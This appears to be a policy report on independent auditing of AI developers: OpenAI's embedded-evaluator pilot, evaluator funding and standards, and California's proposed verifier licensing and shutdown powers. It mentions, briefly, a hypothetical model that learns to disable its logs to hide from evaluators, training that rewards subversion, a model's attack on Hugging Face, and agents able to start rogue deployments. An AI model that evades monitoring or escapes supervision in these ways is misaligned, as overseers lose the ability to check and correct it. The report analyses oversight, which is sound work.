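Even so, much would remain hidden, because Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator might find nothing wrong with Cedar's reinforcement learning because Cedar had learned to switch off logs before that stage, by imitating transcripts from an older model that did so.

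OpenAI can also withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. It could withhold training tasks for the last reason, since a rival would like to copy good ones. Suppose Cedar's run had 5,000 kinds of task and subversion was rewarded in ten of them. An evaluator who examined 200 kinds at random would have only about a one in three chance of seeing any of the ten. She could use software to search all 5,000, but only if Larkfield shared them all.

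Some evidence isn't in the files. Cedar might switch off the log without recording why, and the monitoring records show only what the monitor detected. An engineer might remember that the grader was broken for a week but not be on the list of people the evaluator may interview. After four months of careful work, the evaluator could fairly write that she found no reward for subversion in the tasks she saw from one run. That finding is useful but much narrower than "training did not incentivise subversion", and a reader who saw only a headline might not notice the difference.

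### The terms

The groups have different agreements with OpenAI. Apollo and Transluce have published the most about theirs.

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| More access | Can ask; OpenAI decides | Can ask; OpenAI decides |
| Staff it can speak to | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
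| What OpenAI can have removed from the report | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Findings on models OpenAI only uses internally | No general ban announced | Not for publication |
| What it can say about limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

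OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or cut it from the report, simply because it is unfavourable. This protection is important but could be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing transcript may also reveal how a monitor works, and OpenAI could honestly give that as its reason for removing the transcript.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for two days in August, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

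The rule has a reasonable purpose, because people misremember and an engineer on one team may be wrong about another team. But it leaves OpenAI to confirm facts that may count against it, and the public might learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something without learning what it was.

The limits on contact are a bigger problem. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must also be recorded and that Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's computers. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning is unlikely to say so under those conditions. Anthropic's agreement with METR has looser limits on contact.

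The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models fits badly with a programme meant to examine internal use. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its supervisors and that the released models didn't, the public would hear only about the released models. The ban would also have covered any finding about the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, directly if necessary. The committee is independent of the company's management but is part of the foundation's board, so any dispute it settles is still settled inside OpenAI. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention any appeal to a regulator or outside arbitrator.

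OpenAI's conflict-of-interest protocols cover disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluated. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is unavoidable when outsiders get access to unreleased models, but a company that approves each person could also keep out a reviewer it expected to be harsh, and this would be hard to detect from outside.

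### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

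Slack would be especially useful for checking the claim about internal use. If an agent did something strange on a real project, someone probably mentioned it to a colleague before anyone wrote a formal report, and many such cases may never lead to a report. Slack also contains many messages unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has a fair reason to hesitate before opening all of it, but it could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss model behaviour.

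Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied that the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also pointed out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

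OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic has admitted the same. A pilot with limited access is also a sensible start. But nobody needs a technical standard to see that an employee can usually talk to colleagues without asking the company first. The pilot falls short of what Altman promised, going by the ordinary meaning of his words. Thezvi is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups and gave them valuable questions.

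The critics include three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October. They have since said they worry that the company is retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise "was just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

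Korbak knows better than most what outside investigators need from OpenAI, but as a dismissed employee he may also have a grievance. NPR doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals or establish that they had anything to do with contact with evaluators. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could affect the assessments, because an employee who has just seen the evaluators' former contact lose his job may hesitate to volunteer information to the next team.

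### The dispute with Apollo in December

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models act as their developers intend.

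Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Infobae, he said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

Both accounts may be accurate. Chen confirmed that the run is the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and such a run is one part of one model's training. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell which side is being unreasonable.

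Apollo's conclusions will depend on whether the scope grows. With one run, it could assess a narrow version of the claim about training incentives, much as the evaluator did with Cedar. It couldn't assess the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, because training records don't show what a model did when OpenAI's engineers used it. OpenAI said in its announcement that Apollo would draw on evidence from training, safety testing and internal use. But it described access in detail only for the first stage of the assessment, so it may still intend to provide the rest later.

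In a memo on the agreement, Nightingale's researchers call the access insufficient and predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would be awkward for OpenAI, but it might do the company little harm if the public took it to mean that Apollo had looked and found nothing. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is therefore important, because it lets Apollo list the claims it couldn't test and say which missing records prevented it.

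None of the four groups appears to have published findings from the pilot by early December 2026. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January, and Apollo has not announced a date for its final report.

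## Who pays, staffs and sets standards for evaluators

Rules requiring outside evaluation work only if qualified evaluators are available and somebody pays them. There were few such evaluators in autumn 2026. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field consisted of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### A small field

METR takes no fees from AI companies and has relied on donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a donor initiative, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. This was a single grant two years ago, so METR may well have much more to spend today. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion over five years. Together, that would be about $400 million a year, more than 20 times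 METR's 2024 grant.

Apollo plans to send six people to OpenAI for four months, which adds up to two years of work for one person. If ten developers each needed an assessment of that size twice a year, about 40 full-time specialists would be enough. Finding 40 who understand frontier models and have no ties to those ten companies is harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers.

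A strict rule on personal ties shrinks the already small pool of qualified evaluators. Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers of its risk reports excludes anyone who is related to or lives with one of its employees. Under its more flexible recent policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. Choosing between these approaches is probably hardest in alignment, where much of the relevant experience comes from working at AI companies.

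Short notice makes the shortage worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. To accept such offers, an evaluator has to keep skilled staff free, which a small nonprofit can rarely afford.

Evaluators' shared background has also become a political problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger. Hiring a large consultancy avoids the complaint about such ties but can create a commercial conflict of interest, as it did with Accenture.

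### Ways to pay for an evaluation

Every way of paying evaluators leaves them some reason to be lenient. The shared industry fund in the table is so far only a proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026).

| Who pays | Example | What could make the evaluator lenient |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fee | Accenture at Anthropic | Fear of losing the contract |
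| Donors | METR | Fear of losing access to unreleased models |
| Donors, while the developer gives computing credits | METR's Hugging Face investigation | Fear of losing access or credits |
| A government | UK AISI | Political pressure, and fear of losing access that companies grant voluntarily |
| The industry, through a shared fund | The proposed US clearinghouse | Fear that developers will leave the fund |

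In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they leave out of their reports to keep their access and contracts.

Evaluators funded by donations don't have to worry about losing contracts with the laboratories, but they still depend on them for access to models. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has no fee to lose, so the pressure he describes must come mostly from its need for access to the next model.

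Donors can also have priorities of their own. The Audacious Project's money was for tests of dangerous capabilities, not for tests of what models are inclined to do. But an evaluator without paying clients can at least choose questions that no client would pay to have answered. For example, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied alignment as well as capabilities in its work on four developers' internal models, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment.

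Computing credits can give a developer influence over an evaluation even though they don't pay anyone's salary. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on about $400,000 worth of credits, and a developer that offered half as much could reduce the scope of such an investigation without refusing any requests. An evaluator can guard against this by agreeing on the amount before the work starts and publishing it, as METR did.

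Government funding avoids most of these commercial ties, but in the United States the Federation of American Scientists worries about political influence. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

Caroline Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia have proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Siegel Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that pooling the money would avoid repeating the mistakes of the credit-rating business. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment, though it is paying Accenture directly.

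Pooling developers' fees could change auditors' incentives considerably. The hypothetical verifier earned $5 million a year from Larkfield and had a 30 per cent chance of losing the contract if it wrote a harsh report. An honest report therefore had an expected cost of $1.5 million, against $600,000 for a lenient one. Now suppose that ten developers each pay $5 million a year into a fund, and ten auditors share the work equally. If Larkfield leaves the fund over a harsh report, each auditor loses $500,000 a year. At the same 30 per cent chance, the expected cost of an honest report falls to $150,000, so a lenient report is no longer the less expensive choice.

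The weakness is that participation would be voluntary. If the assigned auditors were all strict, several developers could leave together, and the auditors would know this. A compulsory levy would fix that but wouldn't determine what auditors get to see, so a law would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

### Attempts at common standards

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged advanced AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also urged the companies to admit several evaluation groups instead of one and to give all of them the same access as the companies' own safety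 employees.

These terms cover how evaluators would work, and the radio station didn't report whether the letter asks for any particular kind of test. The access would suit alignment evaluation well, since safety employees can usually study a model during training and see records of its internal use. Neither Anthropic's agreement with METR nor OpenAI's pilot fully meets these terms. Anthropic comes closer, but in mid-October it had only one evaluator with that level of access, and it can require some redactions.

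The same month, a new AI evaluation group officially launched in New York before United Nations officials. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, gave the closing remarks and called on countries and AI companies to set up standards committees. He spoke of products that could "cause havoc with banking, with our infrastructure". An AI agent could do this on its own initiative or on a criminal's orders. In his reported remarks, McNerney didn't say whether the committees should deal with alignment.

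Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Jefferson Public Radio's report on the statement does not specify which kinds of evaluation. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could use their combined economic weight to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that an international framework will make much progress before the United States has a domestic one. He has a point, because most major developers are American and other countries could mainly threaten to restrict access to their markets.

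More technical guidance exists, and some of it favours capability tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, wrote a best practice document for third-party evaluators. It covers automated evaluations, such as sets of multiple-choice questions, because new evaluators will probably start with them, and it concentrates on tests that already exist. The network describes the evaluations covered as "largely capability evaluations". This is a sensible way to get more evaluators started, but an organisation that relied on this document alone would learn little about how to set up a scenario in which an agent might misbehave without being asked to.

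Guidance on disclosure is easier to apply to alignment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, consists of minimum operating conditions and questions about an evaluation's circumstances and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed its four business days with Astra through AEF-1. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, advises evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error, and to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. For an alignment evaluation, the limitations would include signs that the model had recognised the test, and an evaluator would have good reason to withhold the scenarios to keep them out of the next model's training data.

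Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which range from time-limited audits to continuous ones. The audits verify the developer's claims about safety and security, which can include a claim that a model has no tendency to evade control. If a developer makes no such claim, its auditor would need some other standard that requires an alignment test, and there is currently no agreed one.

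Experts disagree about whether writing standards into law improves evaluations. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from commissioning tests for show. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues found that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for an assessor to win internal support for deeper changes. Both effects seem likely. Westmere, the invented company in the Illinois example, might run its 1,000 alignment scenarios only because it had to, but without the requirement it might run none, like Larkfield.

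Standards can also protect the companies that help to write them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology co-wrote a September paper warning of capture and of "regulatory moats", requirements that established firms can meet more easily than new rivals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The warning is timely because OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. The bill limits the danger somewhat by applying its most expensive requirement, the use of a licensed verifier, only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue.

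### California's expert group

In September, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts by executive order and asked them whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. He also asked them to consider how the state and companies could shut down a dangerous model.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official release of 18 November, lists four members:

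- Jason Goldman, the White House's first chief digital officer, who had led product work at Google and Twitter;
- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who proposed licensed private regulators with Jack Clark in 2023;
- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

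The state's Government Operations Agency developed the 85-page report in consultation with them and the Office of Emergency Services. The report is meant partly to ensure that auditors assess risk accurately and don't produce "regulatory theater", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) puts it.

The state, not the companies, should set baseline audit standards, and companies should have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed independent verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would reverse much of SB 813, which doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier. It would also go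 further than the Illinois audit, because a company's own framework would no longer determine what is measured.

It is less clear whether small firms would have to comply. The governor's office refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", but UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models.

The governor's list of main recommendations doesn't mention embedded evaluators, but a verifier could hardly test a model throughout its training without being inside the company, or at least connected to its systems, for months at a time.

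The report also recommends that the state license verifiers and have the power to revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or technical skill. It recommends only that the state "consider" having officials assign evaluations to verifiers, which leaves legislators room to drop the idea. Assignment would do more for independence than licensing, because a licensed verifier can still worry about losing its next contract.

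Another recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cloud, rather than to the evaluators. The surcharge would make auditing more expensive, giving companies a small incentive to buy fewer hours unless the state fixes the amount of work. A public cloud might help evaluators analyse transcripts without a developer's credits, but it wouldn't let them run a closed model that stays on the developer's servers.

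The report addresses alignment mainly as a loss-of-control risk. Officials could stop a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. The report would also extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control scenarios such as the Hugging Face attack, and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the baseline standards would include an alignment evaluation, which would require Larkfield to find out how often Cedar tries to escape supervision. If the standards required only capability tests, officials would have little warning before they needed to use the shutdown power.

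Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's previous expert group, was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Safety advocates also supported the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). CalMatters points out that the report covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and job losses. Its co-authors respond that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

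Bogen had argued in September that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". A shutdown power and compulsory standards are such tools. But in the statement CalMatters quotes, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to put only full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He could support compulsory evaluation too, but he didn't commit to it there.

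Newsom doesn't want to wait for his successor. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can't introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December, which leaves them a little over two weeks to decide on licences, assigned auditors and standards that don't yet exist.
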